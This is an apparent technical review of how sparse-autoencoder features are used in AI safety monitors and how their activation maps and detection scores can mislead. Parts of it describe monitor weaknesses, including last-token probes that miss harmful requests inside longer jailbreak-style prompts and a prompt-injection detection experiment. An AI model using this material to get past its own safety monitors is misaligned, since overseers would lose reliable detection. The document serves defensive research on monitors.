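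However, matching distributions don't show that the alarms were right in individual answers. In this invented example, each position is a percentage of the answer's length:

| Answer | Marked onset | First alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% |

The two distributions are identical, yet the monitor is late in two answers and early in the other two, by up to 60% of the answer's length. Subtracting the onset position from the alarm position in each answer would show these errors, and Fang and colleagues had the marks they needed to do this.

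Several choices in the test further limit what it can show. The 300 answers came from cases where the dangerous span was easy to locate, so they provide little evidence about answers in which the harm builds up gradually. Relative positions also hide absolute delays, since 5% of a 40-token answer is two tokens, but 5% of a 1,000-token answer is 50. The results also depend on the threshold, because raising it can only delay or remove an alarm. Answers without an alarm have no position to plot, so readers need a count of missed answers alongside the distributions.

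Zhao and colleagues did compare where the alarm came with where the unsafe content began in each answer. Because annotators often disagree about single tokens, the researchers asked them to mark the first unsafe sentence and dropped answers with inconsistent marks. In nearly 86% of the remaining 813 answers, the first token that Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged was in the marked sentence. To prevent stray alarms, the system flagged a token only if both it and the token before it were classified as unsafe or controversial.

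This seems to contradict the finding that Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream is usually early, but both results could be correct. Suppose the marked sentence is 25 tokens long in a 100-token answer, with its dangerous words at the end. An alarm on the sentence's third token would count as a hit under the sentence rule, even though it comes more than 20 tokens before the first dangerous word. The two results also come from different samples of answers.

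Any such test depends on a rule for where harm begins. In *SafeRI*, Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for models that process images and text, using the hidden state just before the first clearly risky token as the positive example. They note that unsafe content can emerge gradually or depend on context, so its onset can't always be pinned to one token. A detector that followed their rule perfectly would appear one token early under Fang and colleagues' rule.

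### Which SAE produced the maps

Fang and colleagues describe their SAE in two different ways. In the abstract and introduction, they say they use publicly available SAEs trained on the base model, and they also call the SAEs pretrained in the ICML 2026 abstract. When they describe the experiments, they say they trained an SAE on Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen. They don't name the SAE in either place. They also describe the activation function as Top-K in one appendix and ReLU in another. The choice of function affects which tokens are blank on an activation map.

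Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-8B* (2026) lists a public SAE by Adam Karvonen for layer 18 of the right base model, with about 65,000 features. The listing is dated April 2026, a month after the preprint, and does not connect the SAE with NExT-Guard.

NExT-Guard needs no token labels either way, since SAEs train without labels, but it needs no training only if someone else had already trained the SAE. The choice of SAE also matters for the maps. An SAE trained on Qwen3-8B may describe Qwen3Guard's hidden states less accurately, because later safety training changed the model. Without knowing which SAE was used, other researchers can't redraw the maps or inspect the features that Fang and colleagues left out.

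### A variant that assumes the features are grounded

Fang and colleagues also built a version trained on token labels that they generated from the features. They chose the three features whose activity anywhere in an answer best predicted the whole-text label. They marked a token as unsafe if the answer was harmful and at least one of the three features was active on that token. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict these labels from 10,000 features. It averaged 90.4 on requests and 82.0 on answers, slightly below the main version.

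Requiring a harmful answer removes the features' false alarms on harmless texts, but not their activations in the wrong part of a harmful text. If the three features respond to "Sure, here are the steps", those words become the unsafe tokens and the random forest learns to flag them, though its F1 on whole texts could still be high. The method is a sensible way to train a detector when the features are already known to respond to the harmful words, but its success can't show that they do.

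### What Fang and colleagues could reply

A mixed calibration set can partly replace a location test. If "tell me how to" is as common in harmless requests as in harmful ones, a feature for that phrase has nearly equal means in both groups, and its s_j is close to zero. Fang and colleagues rely on this when they say that a large enough sample averages out irrelevant background. But a larger sample removes only random differences. If the harmful texts in the source datasets are mostly requests for instructions and the harmless ones are mostly chat, adding more texts from the same datasets won't remove that contrast. Fang and colleagues don't report whether phrasing and topic were balanced.

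They could also point out that a monitor has to get only the first alarm right. Once it stops the answer, activity on later tokens no longer matters, so the application doesn't need complete coverage of the span. This is a good reason to measure onset, but it also makes the error in each answer the most relevant number, and the study gives only the distributions.

Harder cases may have no agreed span of harmful text to compare with the activations. Zhao and colleagues dropped inconsistent annotations for a similar reason. Testing only the easy cases is legitimate if the conclusion is also limited to answers with explicit and localised harm.

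The word "faithful" also has a defensible meaning here. Because c_t is a weighted sum, s_j v_j(y_t) is exactly what feature j contributes to the alarm at token t. A map of these products would therefore be faithful to the detector's arithmetic, even if every coloured word were harmless. Grounding is a separate property. The maps support it for the features and texts shown, but the study doesn't establish it for the 32 features together or for harmful texts in general.

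### A toxicity detector without a trained classifier

In a simpler detector, too, tracing an alarm doesn't show that the alarm has the right cause. The Qwen Team used some of the SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), its collection for seven Qwen models, to detect toxic text in 13 languages. For each language, the team took about 5,000 examples, half of them toxic, and used 4,000 to find features and 1,000 for testing.

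For each feature, they counted how often it was active anywhere in a toxic text and how often it was active anywhere in a clean one:

Δ_f = P(active | toxic) − P(active | clean)

At a given layer, the NExT-Guard study kept the one to ten features with the largest Δ, the share of toxic texts in which a feature is active minus the share of clean texts. The detector flags a text if any of these features is active on any token, however weakly, so it needs no further classifier. Suppose a feature is active in 85% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones, so that Δ is 0.80. On a balanced test set, a detector using only this feature would have a precision of 85/90 (about 94%), a recall of 85% and an F1 of about 0.89.

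For English, the best layer gave an F1 above 0.90 in both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, and adding more than a few features helped little. With only 10% of the labeled examples for finding features, the method kept about 99% of its performance. Features found in English transferred well to Russian and French, less well to Arabic and Chinese, and worst to Amharic.

The transfer to Russian is evidence that the feature does not respond to the spelling of particular English insults. But a feature for an angry tone would also transfer, and it could activate on an exclamation mark or on "you" rather than on the insult.

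The Qwen Team emphasises that every alarm can be traced to a feature, a layer and a token. This is an advantage over a classifier that mixes thousands of inputs, since a reviewer can look up the token behind each false alarm. But the team does not report how many of those tokens were toxic. Like s_j, both Δ and the detector's verdict depend only on whether a feature is active somewhere in the text.

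Because a single activation of 0.01 is enough to flag a text, a map with a display cutoff could omit the token that triggered the flag. Stray activations are also more likely in long texts. If a feature is active on one harmless token in a thousand, independently of the others, it would flag about 5% of harmless 50-token texts but 63% of harmless 1,000-token texts. Checking the traced tokens on a few hundred toxic test texts would show whether a high F1 comes with good grounding.

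### Reading the two results together

Detection and grounding scores are high or low only relative to a baseline. A detector that flags everything in a balanced test set has an F1 of 0.67, so 0.70 is a poor result. For grounding, the baseline is a within-text AUROC of 0.5.

A feature can also have a low detection score because it detects only one kind of harm. If privacy violations are 10% of the harmful texts, a perfect privacy feature has a recall of 10% and an F1 of only 0.18. Researchers who rank features by F1 alone would discard it, although it could be useful alongside other features. NExT-Guard and the toxicity detector both have high detection scores, but without a grounding score it is unclear which of the first two rows they belong in.

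| Detection score | Grounding | What this suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Good | The feature separates the texts and is active on the dangerous words. It may still be a keyword feature. | Test it on harmless texts with the same words, and on harmful texts from new sources. |
| High | Poor | The feature may track phrasing, topic or style that accompanies harm in this test set. It may also respond to the harm a few tokens late. | Look at where it is active. Add harmless texts with the same surroundings and harmful texts with different ones, then measure detection again. |
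| Low | Good | With low recall, the feature probably covers one kind of harm. With low precision, it probably responds to a word that harmless texts also contain. | Measure recall for each kind of harm and read the false alarms. Combine narrow features with others. |
| Low | Poor | The feature is probably unrelated to harm, or there is an error in the layer, the input format or the pooling. | Check the computation on a few texts and try other layers. If nothing changes, drop the feature. |

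## How the choice of example texts can mislead

An activation map shows a feature on one text, and researchers usually choose a text on which the feature is most active. They run a large collection through the model, sort the texts by the feature's highest activation in each, and show the first few. Most features are inactive on most texts, so this is a quick way to find examples and guess what a feature represents. But it leaves out the texts further down the list, which a detector also has to handle.

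### The safety features in *Scaling Monosemanticity*

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues illustrated each of their safety features with a handful of excerpts from the 20 texts that activated it most. The excerpts for the biological-weapons feature discuss how disease-causing agents could be modified or spread. The collection these texts came from contained no conversations in Claude's chat format, so the excerpts can't show how the feature behaves on a user's request. Templeton and colleagues wrote that their work did not show any feature to be "actually useful for safety", only that many seemed plausibly useful.

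"Scaling Monosemanticity" looked beyond the top examples for four features, which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. For each feature, Claude 3 Opus rated how well the text fitted the feature's description across roughly 1,000 activations of all strengths. A rating of 3 meant the feature cleanly identified the highlighted text. The scale penalised activations in the wrong place by giving only 1 when the feature was related to the context but not to anything near the highlighted text.

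The descriptions fitted strong activations well but weaker ones less well. The bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use. Weak activations might represent low confidence or a related idea, or might be SAE errors.

Templeton and colleagues were not very worried about this, because the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. That is a good argument when researchers want to steer a model, but a detector with a low threshold, such as the Qwen Team's toxicity detector, also acts on weak activations. In addition, the four features were chosen because they were easy to interpret, and none was a safety feature.

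### A clean top 20

An invented case shows how far the top examples can be from the rest. Suppose a collection of 100,000 texts includes 1,000 harmful ones. A feature is active on 500 of the harmful texts and 4,950 of the harmless ones:

| Highest activation in the text | Harmful texts | Harmless texts | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 to 8 | 260 | 200 | 57% |
| 1 to 4 | 150 | 1,250 | 11% |
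| Above 0, below 1 | 50 | 3,500 | 1% |
| All active texts | 500 | 4,950 | 9% |

The top 20 texts all come from the first row. If they are instructions for making explosives, a researcher will reasonably call this an explosives feature, even though 91% of the texts that activate it are harmless, perhaps recipes, chemistry homework and furniture manuals. Drawing 20 texts at random from all those that activate the feature would make the problem obvious, because only about two would be harmful.

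A detector that flags any activation of this feature has a precision of 9% and a recall of 50%. A threshold of 4 raises precision to 60% and lowers recall to 30%. The top 20 texts give a fair impression only of a detector with a threshold of 8, which makes no false alarms but misses 96% of the harmful texts. In a larger collection, the top 20 are even less typical because they make up a smaller fraction of the active texts.

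### Patterns in random directions

The pattern in the top examples can also depend on which collection of texts they come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using BERT, an early transformer language model. They ran the model on 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each sentence, they kept one vector of 768 numbers from the final layer, and they called each coordinate a neuron.

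The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with dates and described events such as an air battle. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone who had seen only one of these collections could have felt confident about what the neuron responds to.

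To find out how common this was, two annotators read sets of ten sentences and recorded any pattern they saw. They knew which collection each set came from, but not whether the sentences were top examples or chosen at random. Some of the top examples came from random directions, which nobody had trained or selected to represent anything.

| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
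|---|---|---|---|
| The top of a neuron's list | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) |
| The top of a random direction's list | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) |
| A random draw | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) |

The samples are small, but the gap between top examples and random sentences is large, so the patterns were mostly real similarities between sentences. They weren't evidence that a neuron was special, because random directions produced them equally often. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

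Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region of the vector space, so the furthest sentences differ from one collection to the next.

SAE features can also look different depending on the collection of texts. A safety feature that looks specific among web pages may look much less so among medical questions or requests for help with code. The 82% figure is harder to apply to SAE features, because BERT's neurons, unlike SAE features, were not trained to be inactive on most text, and because a single vector per sentence doesn't show which token is responsible.

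There is also some evidence that readable patterns don't always appear in a newer model. In a few case studies, Templeton and colleagues built directions in Claude 3 Sonnet by subtracting the hidden states for negative examples from those for positive ones. They couldn't interpret any of these directions from the top examples. They also found randomly chosen SAE features much easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. A researcher can't assume either result will hold for a new SAE, so the random-direction control is worth repeating.

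### Explanations written by language models

An SAE has too many features for people to read, so researchers often have a language model describe them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. GPT-4o-mini received up to 15 of a feature's top-activating sequences and wrote a short description. A second copy of the model used the description to predict which of 100 other sequences would activate the feature. Half of them did, at various strengths, and the other half were random sequences that did not. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5.

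Testing a description on weaker activations is better than reading the top examples, because a description that fits only the strongest cases scores lower. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) includes a similar check, which rescores the explanations using only randomly selected fragments.

Random negatives can still hide a description that is too broad. Suppose a feature is active only on pistols, but its description is "weapons". Random web text rarely mentions knives or bombs, so a test on it will seldom expose the mistake.

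Neuronpedia described one feature in Qwen3-4B as English negative contractions with "n't". In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the feature was active on "can't" but had zero activation on "won't" and "don't".

SAGE is a system of language-model agents meant to catch such errors. It starts with ten top examples and four possible explanations, writes new texts to test each explanation, measures the feature's activation on them, and accepts, revises or rejects the explanation. Han and colleagues compared it with Neuronpedia's method at four layers in each of three models, with GPT-5 writing the explanations for both. On one measure, how reliably new texts written from an explanation activated the feature, SAGE did better at all 12 layers. It scored 0.67 against 0.12 for Neuronpedia's method at layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, and 0.97 against 0.75 at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Each score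 is based on only ten features.

Templeton and colleagues had done something similar by hand. One of their features was active on a misspelled variable name in Python code, so it could have represented typos or Python. When they tested other misspellings, the feature was active on those in C and Scheme but not on those in ordinary English. It was also active on division by zero, so they concluded that it represented a broad variety of errors in code. Texts like these are useful for refuting an explanation, but they don't show how often a feature is active on ordinary text.

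### Controls with random weights

A high explanation score could come from something other than what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies of them with random weights. In the main test, a language model read a feature's explanation and judged whether the feature was active on the marked tokens in an example. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were often similar. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random input vector every time it appeared.

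The features differed, however, in that those in the random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, and they became no more abstract in later layers. So a feature for the word "bomb" could have a good explanation and consistent top examples in a network that has learned nothing about bombs. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks, along with measures of how abstract features are.

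Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and restricted the SAE. In one version, each feature's decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The average explanation score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. This control is weaker than its resemblance to the BERT result suggests, because a direction could end up 37 degrees from where it started, and the encoder, which determines the activations on a map, was free to learn.

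The version with a frozen random encoder is a closer match to a random direction, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. So random activation patterns can look meaningful, but most didn't in this test.

Comparing trained models with random ones shows a clearer difference when researchers know what the features should represent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a study of models trained on chess games, in which researchers could check SAE features against the position on the board. The best SAEs scored 0.48 on a measure of how well single features matched properties of the board, while SAEs for a random network scored 0.11. Researchers could check safety features in the same way, using texts in which people have marked the harmful words.

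### Samples with no harmless texts

If every text in a sample is harmful, every top example will be harmful too, whatever the feature responds to. Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, had this problem when building a filter for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They trained an SAE on 1,500 harmful prompts that all began with "Okay, here is a hypothetical scenario". One feature activated most strongly on "here" in all of its top texts.

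They noticed this because they looked at individual tokens. Of 8,192 features, 473 were active enough to study. They had GPT-4.1 label each of these from a list of its top 100 tokens, and classed 339 as "junk" features, which responded to boilerplate, punctuation and common words, and 134 as "rich" features, which responded to meaningful words.

Removing the junk features was sensible, but a meaningful word isn't necessarily a sign of harm, and the researchers had not yet compared the rich features with harmless text. When they did, the simplest filter, which blocked a prompt if any rich feature exceeded its threshold, caught 92.8% of harmful prompts but also blocked 91.2% of harmless ones. A stricter filter, which required at least eight rich features to exceed their thresholds on the same token, caught 78.8% of harmful prompts and blocked 21.6% of harmless ones. The features contained some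 information about harm, but their top examples from harmful prompts didn't show how many false alarms they would cause.

### Harmful texts on which a feature is silent

Top examples also can't show what a feature misses. A feature can miss relevant texts because of feature splitting, in which a larger SAE divides a concept among several narrower features. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest SAE, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A feature for violence could split in the same way into features for guns, knives and beatings. Each would have convincing top examples but fail to activate on most violent texts.

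In feature absorption, a general feature goes silent exactly where a more specific one is active. Its remaining activations can still be accurate, so its top examples look no different. Shi and colleagues present a small model of why SAE training can favour this. In terms of weapons, suppose a language model has a direction w₁ for weapons and a perpendicular direction w₂ for explosives, both of length 1. The hidden state is w₁ on a text about guns and w₁ + w₂ on a text about explosives. An SAE can represent the second text in two ways:

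| | Weapons feature | Explosives feature | Direction of the explosives feature | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 1 | 1 | w₂ | 2 |
| Absorption | 0 | 1 | w₁ + w₂ | 1 |

Both versions rebuild the hidden state exactly. In the second, the encoder computes the weapons activation from w₁ − w₂, which gives 1 for guns and 0 for explosives. The total activation is lower, so a training penalty on activations favours absorption. Templeton and colleagues also multiplied each activation by the length of the feature's direction, but the penalty would still fall, from 2 to about 1.41.

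Shi and colleagues also describe a case in a real model, Gemma-2-2B. A feature for words beginning with S had an F1 of 0.81 but did not activate on "short"; a feature for that word activated instead. Setting the "short" feature to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, so this feature apparently carried the first-letter information instead. The tests on trained models covered only spelling, so it is unclear how common absorption is among safety features.

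Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured such gaps without assuming a cause. They showed a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. In an SAE with a million features, 1,347 of the features they tested had an explanation score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) responded to half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer.

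Most well-explained features therefore passed. But Tian and colleagues had first excluded 79% of the features sampled from this SAE, because they activated too rarely or were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. The excluded features may do worse on the test. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew larger. The test measures gaps only relative to a feature's own examples, so a feature for knife attacks could pass perfectly while missing every shooting.

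When a safety feature does not activate on any token of a harmful request, a closely related feature may be active instead. Researchers should check which other features are active on the same tokens before concluding that the detector missed the harm.

### Labels and expectations

Readers usually see a feature's name above its examples. One of Templeton and colleagues' safety features is named "treacherous turns", a term from AI safety for an AI that cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. The printed excerpts are about more ordinary betrayals. In one, a company has completed a takeover; in another, a platform brings in advertising once it dominates the market; in a third, a prosecutor may break a promise after a confession. Without the name, a reader might have described the feature as breaking a promise after gaining an advantage, which also fits the excerpts but doesn't sound like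 a warning about AI.

Readers can find patterns even without a name to guide them. In the BERT study, at least one of the two annotators saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets of sentences. Ratings therefore need controls. Tian and colleagues asked people to judge how closely a new text resembled a feature's examples, without telling them whether it was a real activating text, a text written for a different feature, or a generated text that had failed to activate the feature. The raters called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the examples, close to the 83% for real activating texts. They rated no text written for a different feature above "weakly related", which shows that they were not simply accepting everything and that the failures were real gaps in the features.

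### Drawing a better sample

Top examples remain useful for forming a first guess. To test the guess, researchers need texts that played no part in choosing or naming the feature:

1. Before looking at any maps, fix the texts, the threshold and the rule for what counts as a good activation. This prevents the kind of hand-picking that weakens the NExT-Guard maps.
2. Draw harmful and harmless texts at random from several sources, and give both groups the same format and opening words.
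3. Within each group, sample from every range of activation, including zero. The harmful texts at zero reveal what the feature misses.
4. Remove the feature's name and the harm labels, shuffle the maps and give them to at least two readers. Include some maps of unrelated features.
5. Put random directions through the same process, each with a cutoff that makes it active on as many tokens as the real feature. If the researchers picked the best of 10,000 features, they should also pick the best of 10,000 random directions, because a search that large will turn up some good matches by chance.

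After sampling by range, researchers need to weight each range by the number of texts in it. In the invented case, five texts from each of the four ranges would give about eight harmful texts out of 20, or 42%. Weighting brings the estimate back to the true 9%. Researchers should also weight the harmful and harmless groups if their proportions in the sample differ from those the detector will encounter.

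A good result means more when the sample is larger. If a feature is inactive on 20 random harmless texts, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 300 such texts, the limit falls to 1%. The 20 texts that activate the feature most strongly give no such limit, because they are not a random sample.

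## Why a feature can respond after the risky words or far from them

Even with a well-chosen sample of texts, a map of token activations can make a useful feature seem to respond in the wrong place. A left-to-right model hasn't processed the whole of a harmful phrase until it reaches the last token, so a feature that detects the phrase may become active there, on the next full stop or at the end of the prompt. A punctuation feature would also be active on that full stop.

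### Phrases that become harmful at the last word

In "Tell me how to break into her house", the word "break" could still continue as "break the news to her", and "break into" could continue as "break into the film industry". The burglary is explicit only at "house". A burglary feature could therefore be correctly inactive on three of the four marked tokens.

Some evidence suggests that models also gather information at the end of a phrase. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) cites earlier work in which models concentrated information about a name at its last token, and another study in which the hidden state at a full stop contained summary information about the sentence before it.

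Later text can also change what a phrase means. If the next sentence is "She has lost her keys and is standing next to me", the request is probably harmless, but the activations on "break into her house" don't change, so only later tokens can reflect the new meaning.

### Two readings of an active full stop

Suppose the message now ends with a full stop: "Thanks for yesterday. Tell me how to break into her house." A third feature, C, has an activation of 8 on the last full stop and zero everywhere else.

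Feature C may be a summary of the span, in which case the hidden state at the full stop contains the information that the sentence asked for help with a burglary. Or it may be a punctuation feature, whose activation would not indicate harm. Punctuation features seem to exist. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) describes one in the small model SmolLM2 that is active on sentence-ending full stops and ellipses, and another that is active on a range of sentence boundaries. A language model wrote these descriptions from each feature's 16 top contexts, so they are only a first guess.

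The message itself offers a clue, because feature C is inactive on the full stop after "yesterday". This rules out a feature for all full stops, but not one for full stops at the end of a request. To separate the readings, a researcher can keep the full stop and make the request harmless:

| Sentence before the full stop | Summary of the harm | Any full stop | End of a request |
|---|---|---|---|
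| "Thanks for yesterday" | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| "Tell me how to get to her house" | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| "Tell me how to break into her house" | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The harmless request in the middle row distinguishes the summary feature from both kinds of punctuation feature. Removing the full stop from the harmful request is less informative, because a real summary feature might also need a punctuation mark to respond on. Even if feature C passes, it could be summarising the words "break into" rather than the harm, and other pairs are needed to check this.

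### Evidence that models store meaning at punctuation

The most direct evidence comes from *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. Each story ended with an unfinished sentence such as "John feels very", and the researchers measured how far the model scored the correct word, "excited" or "nervous", above the other.

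Tigges and colleagues then copied internal values from a story with the opposite preferences into the original run, at chosen tokens only. They held the model's attention fixed so that it could not draw on other tokens instead. Copying the values at the two commas after the preferences reduced the model's preference for the right word by 37%. Copying the values at the words before the commas, but not at the commas themselves, reduced it by 38%. The commas therefore mattered about as much as the words that expressed the feeling.

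Punctuation mattered more when the relevant words were further away. In a version with full stops, changing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrases before them. When the researchers inserted 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, the ratio rose to 1.15.

The pattern also appeared in real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues took reviews that the model classified correctly and removed the sentiment direction from its hidden states. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62% when they removed it at every token, and to 82% when they removed it only at commas. Removing random directions at every token changed the result by less than 1%. Nearly half of the effect came from commas, although the commas in these reviews didn't always follow an emotional phrase.

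In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a network to reconstruct the preceding text from the hidden states at a single token, rather than looking for a particular concept. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, reconstruction worked best from punctuation and from determiners such as "the", and worst from nouns and adjectives. This shows that the hidden states at punctuation contain information about earlier text, but not that the model uses it there.

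Models differ greatly in how much they rely on punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on short logic puzzles. In one test they set the hidden states at full stops and question marks to zero, and in another they set all the others to zero. The punctuation marks were both necessary and sufficient for good accuracy in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model, and no layer in a Gemma model.

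Chauhan and colleagues also replaced the hidden state at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one after "Ben is purple", then asked the model whether Ben was purple. In the DeepSeek model, answers matched the sentence the new state came from about 60% of the time for swaps at layer 4 and about 20% at other layers. In Gemma, the swap had almost no effect.

A full stop could therefore plausibly carry a summary of harm, but researchers have to check for this in the model and layer they are using. They could adapt the exchange by copying the hidden state at feature C's full stop into a run on "Tell me how to get to her house." If the model then refused to give directions, that hidden state would contain information about the burglary that affects the model's behaviour.

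### The last token of the prompt

Detectors often use the last token of the whole prompt, which is usually part of the chat template. A feature active there may be tracking the model's upcoming refusal instead of the harm in the request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by collecting harmful requests a model accepted and harmless ones it refused.

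At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted tended to have hidden states closest to those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the prompt, their hidden states were closer to those of other accepted requests, most of them harmless. In a post under the same title, the researchers add that, among the neighbouring positions they tested, hidden states grouped by harmfulness only at the instruction's last token. The two positions can be only a few template tokens apart, so a map that hides the template would also hide this difference.

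The last token of a prompt can carry useful information about harm, even when it is unrelated to the harmful words and comes long after them. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), a detector for Llama-8B had an F1 of 86.3 with the last token's hidden state and 84.1 with the average over all tokens. Adding 50 harmless tokens to the end of adversarial prompts lowered the last-token score only to 85.0, and adding 200 lowered it to 81.5.

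### Features that stay active across a passage

Hidden states generally carry information forward from earlier tokens. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the hidden states of the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's hidden state. But ordinary SAEs encode each token separately, and many of their features respond to particular words or grammatical patterns.

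In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (ICLR 2026), Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues trained features to vary less from token to token. They set aside 20% of an SAE's features and added a term to the training objective that rewards similar activations on neighbouring tokens of the same text and different activations on tokens from different texts. Without the reward for differences between texts, the features could satisfy the objective by never changing.

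They measured steadiness by taking each active feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the hidden state. In Gemma-2-2B, the average was 0.10 for the steady group, compared with 0.15 for the corresponding group in a similar SAE without the extra term. When they joined four unrelated texts together, the strongest features mostly switched on and off near the boundaries, but some remained active in the next text. In a safety map, such a feature could highlight a harmless question because a harmful one came before it.

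Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained their own Temporal SAEs and again found the steady group smoother than the remaining features in Gemma-2-2B. In Pythia-160M, however, the steady group was less smooth, with average jumps of 0.18 compared with 0.11 for the rest. Bhalla and colleagues had measured 0.09 and 0.17 in the same model. The training objective can therefore produce steady features, but a feature in the steady group is not necessarily steady.

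A feature that responds steadily can also track the wrong thing. Bhalla and colleagues compared the answers that human raters preferred in a safety dataset with those they rejected. Features for crime and violence were more active on the rejected answers, as expected, but so were features for quotations and formal language. The researchers attributed the activity of this second group to the rejected answers usually being longer.

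Luo and colleagues' method applies exponential smoothing to each feature's activations, and training determines how slowly each feature's smoothed value fades. With a weight of 0.99 on the previous value, a single activation of 100 gives a smoothed value of 1 on that token and about 0.6 fifty tokens later, whatever those tokens are. The features that faded most slowly tended to receive new activations at punctuation and conjunctions, while those that faded fastest tended to receive them at nouns.

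Long-memory features can help a monitor detect a risk after the risky words have passed. Luo and colleagues tested this on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page or email that the agent will read. They trained a probe at the end of the untrusted text and applied it up to 350 tokens later. Short-memory features and ordinary SAE features detected injections best at the end of the text, but their accuracy then fell towards chance. Long-memory features retained more of the signal. However, unsmoothed activations remain the better choice for mapping which tokens a feature responds to.

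### Whether a feature for harmful intent should mark a span

Intent is a property of the whole request, so the map of a feature for harmful intent should show activation starting at or soon after the risky words, but not necessarily stopping when they end. For example, if a user writes "break into her house" and then adds "I'm free on Tuesday", the request is still harmful, so the feature can stay active through the added words.

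A score that compares the span with everything outside it would penalise this feature. Suppose a 50-token message has 10 tokens before the span, four in it and 36 after it. The feature is 0 before the span and 1 from the span's first token to the end of the message. Each token in the span scores higher than the 10 earlier tokens and ties with the 36 later ones. If ties count as half, the within-text AUROC is (10 + 18)/46, or about 0.61, not far above chance. If the message had ended with the span, the same feature would have scored 1.0.

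For a steady feature, it is more informative to compare its activations on the tokens before the span with those from the span onwards, and then compare the same positions in a harmless version of the message. A feature for polite tone can be just as steady, but it would rise at the greeting and stay high in both versions.

Some properties of a text may not begin at any particular token. Der and colleagues trained SAEs on the average hidden state over a whole turn of a conversation. One of their examples is the false statement that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-level SAE had features for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the features of an ordinary SAE covered digits and numerical reasoning but not the mistake. They chose this example by hand to show the contrast. A turn-level feature has one value per turn, so it can't be mapped token by token and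 can only be tested by comparing whole texts. Der and colleagues also point out that ordinary SAE features for concepts often activate at scattered positions. This pattern matches neither activation within a marked span nor steady activation across the text.

### Probes that missed requests inside longer prompts

A detector that uses only the last token depends on information about the harm still being available there. Doda (2026) tested this in *Before the Last Token*, using probes modelled on the safety system SafeSwitch. In SafeSwitch, a second component steers the model towards refusal only if a probe on the last prompt token flags the request as harmful.

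Doda used probes for three models, all trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts. The test used harmful requests from the SorryBench collection, first alone and then inside longer prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. It also included XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A score of 0.5 or more counted as a detection.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
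|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests detected | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests detected inside longer prompts | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Longer prompts missed, out of 900 | 250 | 118 | 328 |
| Missed prompts in which Doda could locate the request | 87 | 65 | 127 |
| Highest score on the located request | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.946 |
| Score at the last token of the same prompts | 0.174 | 0.168 | 0.121 |
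| XSTest prompts flagged at the last token | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| XSTest prompts flagged with maximum pooling | 100% | 100% | 100% |

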